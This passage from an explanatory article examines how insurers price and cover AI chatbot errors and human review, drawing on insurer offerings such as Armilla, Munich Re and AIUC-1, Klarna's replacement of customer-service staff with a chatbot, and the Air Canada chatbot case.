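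A firm with too few assets to pay a court judgment would have little reason to hire a reviewer, with or without the exclusion. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should encourage companies to manage AI risks instead of excluding those risks from coverage. The argument seems strongest for small companies, especially if their clients insist on insurance, because an insurer could then require better checking as a condition of coverage.

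### Whether human review lowers the premium

Insurers ask about human review. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, report that underwriters now send questionnaires about companies' rules for using AI, their staff training and their "human-in-the-loop protocols". In Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*, an underwriter at Westfield Specialty says the insurer used to ask only whether and how a customer used AI. It now also asks which models the customer uses and why, and what checks ensure the results are accurate.

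A firm with only nominal review could truthfully tell an insurer that it checks its AI. Unless the insurer asks how often reviewers change the AI's answers, or looks at the logs, it would give that firm the same credit as one with real review.

Francis-Pike and colleagues expect the quality of a company's AI governance, of which human review is only one part, to increasingly influence its premiums and cover. No insurer appears to have published a discount for having a person review a chatbot or AI agent. The car insurer Lemonade does publish a discount, but for using the software. Private discounts may exist, since companies negotiate many commercial policies individually, but outsiders can't tell how much of any reduction is due to human review.

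Review could also affect whether a professional's policy pays at all, which could be worth far more than a discount to a firm facing a large claim. The Legal Intelligencer warns that insurers may argue that unsupervised AI output is not a "professional service", which is what such a policy covers. An accountant who checked an AI-written tax return would then be covered, while one who sent it unread might not be. But review is not a general condition of cover, and an insurer whose policy includes Berkley's exclusion could deny the claim even if the accountant had checked the return.

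### Insurers that cover AI mistakes

Other insurers are taking on AI business that their competitors turn away. The start-up Armilla sells AI cover in partnership with Lloyd's of London, and the German group Munich Re has its own AI insurance, according to the National Law Review. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB offers AI liability cover to small businesses. AXA XL has added some AI risks to its cyber insurance. Doctronic's malpractice policy for prescription renewals is part of the same new market.

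Armilla and Munich Re both base their cover on how well the software performs. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it and pays for losses if the model later does worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Munich Re guarantees that an AI system will reach an agreed level of performance. Under Armilla's approach, Air Canada would have had cover if its chatbot had become less accurate over time. If the chatbot had been wrong about bereavement fares from the first day but no worse overall than expected, the airline might have received nothing.

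An insurer that measures only the software has no reason to charge a company less for having a human reviewer. To justify a lower premium, it would have to measure the accuracy of the answers customers receive. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of the remaining mistakes, customers get correct answers 97.5% of the time. A premium based on that figure would put the first clear price on the reviewer's work.

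AIUC, an American start-up, uses a standard it helped to write, AIUC-1, to insure AI agents. The standard covers security, reliability and accountability, and its controls include flagging high-risk outputs for a person to review. This is more useful than a yes-or-no question about human review, because an outside auditor can test whether the flags work. It also focuses the reviewer's time on the answers most likely to cause expensive harm. But a company has to meet many other requirements to be certified, so even if certified agents got lower premiums, it would be unclear how much of the discount was for human review.

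### Klarna and the price of talking to a person

Companies could also recover the cost of human customer service by charging customers for it. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, has gone further than most in replacing its service staff with AI. In February 2024 it announced that a chatbot built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to the company's profit that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

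At that rate the chatbot would handle 27.6 million conversations a year, for an expected gain of about $1.45 each. If a customer preferred to talk to a person, Klarna would need to earn about that much more from her to make up for it, through a fee or because she kept using the service.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person, and Klarna began a small trial recruiting human agents to work remotely with flexible hours. Some commentators took this as a sign that the chatbot had failed.

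Klarna's later figures do not support that reading. In November 2025 the company estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Its customer service cost per transaction had fallen by about 40% between early 2023 and early 2025. Its own workforce had shrunk from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mostly because it did not replace people who left. Klarna was adding some human agents while software took over more of the work.

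These are Klarna's own estimates, and the company went public in September 2025, so it had good reason to present its use of AI as a success. The fall in its workforce is also weak evidence about customer service, because outside contractors employed most of the agents.

Klarna does not appear to have charged customers extra to speak to a person. In June 2025 Siemiatkowski described human service as a "VIP thing", which suggests he thought some customers would value it highly, but he did not announce a price. Klarna earns much of its revenue from shops, so shoppers who want to speak to someone are often not the ones paying for the service. Siemiatkowski's decision is some evidence that he expected human agents to protect the brand, but it does not show whether customers would have paid $1.45, or even 10 cents, to reach one.

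Letting customers ask for a human agent when they are unhappy with an answer, as Klarna does, is also a weak form of oversight, because the agent can correct only the mistakes that customers notice. Moffatt had no reason to doubt Air Canada's chatbot until after paying for both flights.
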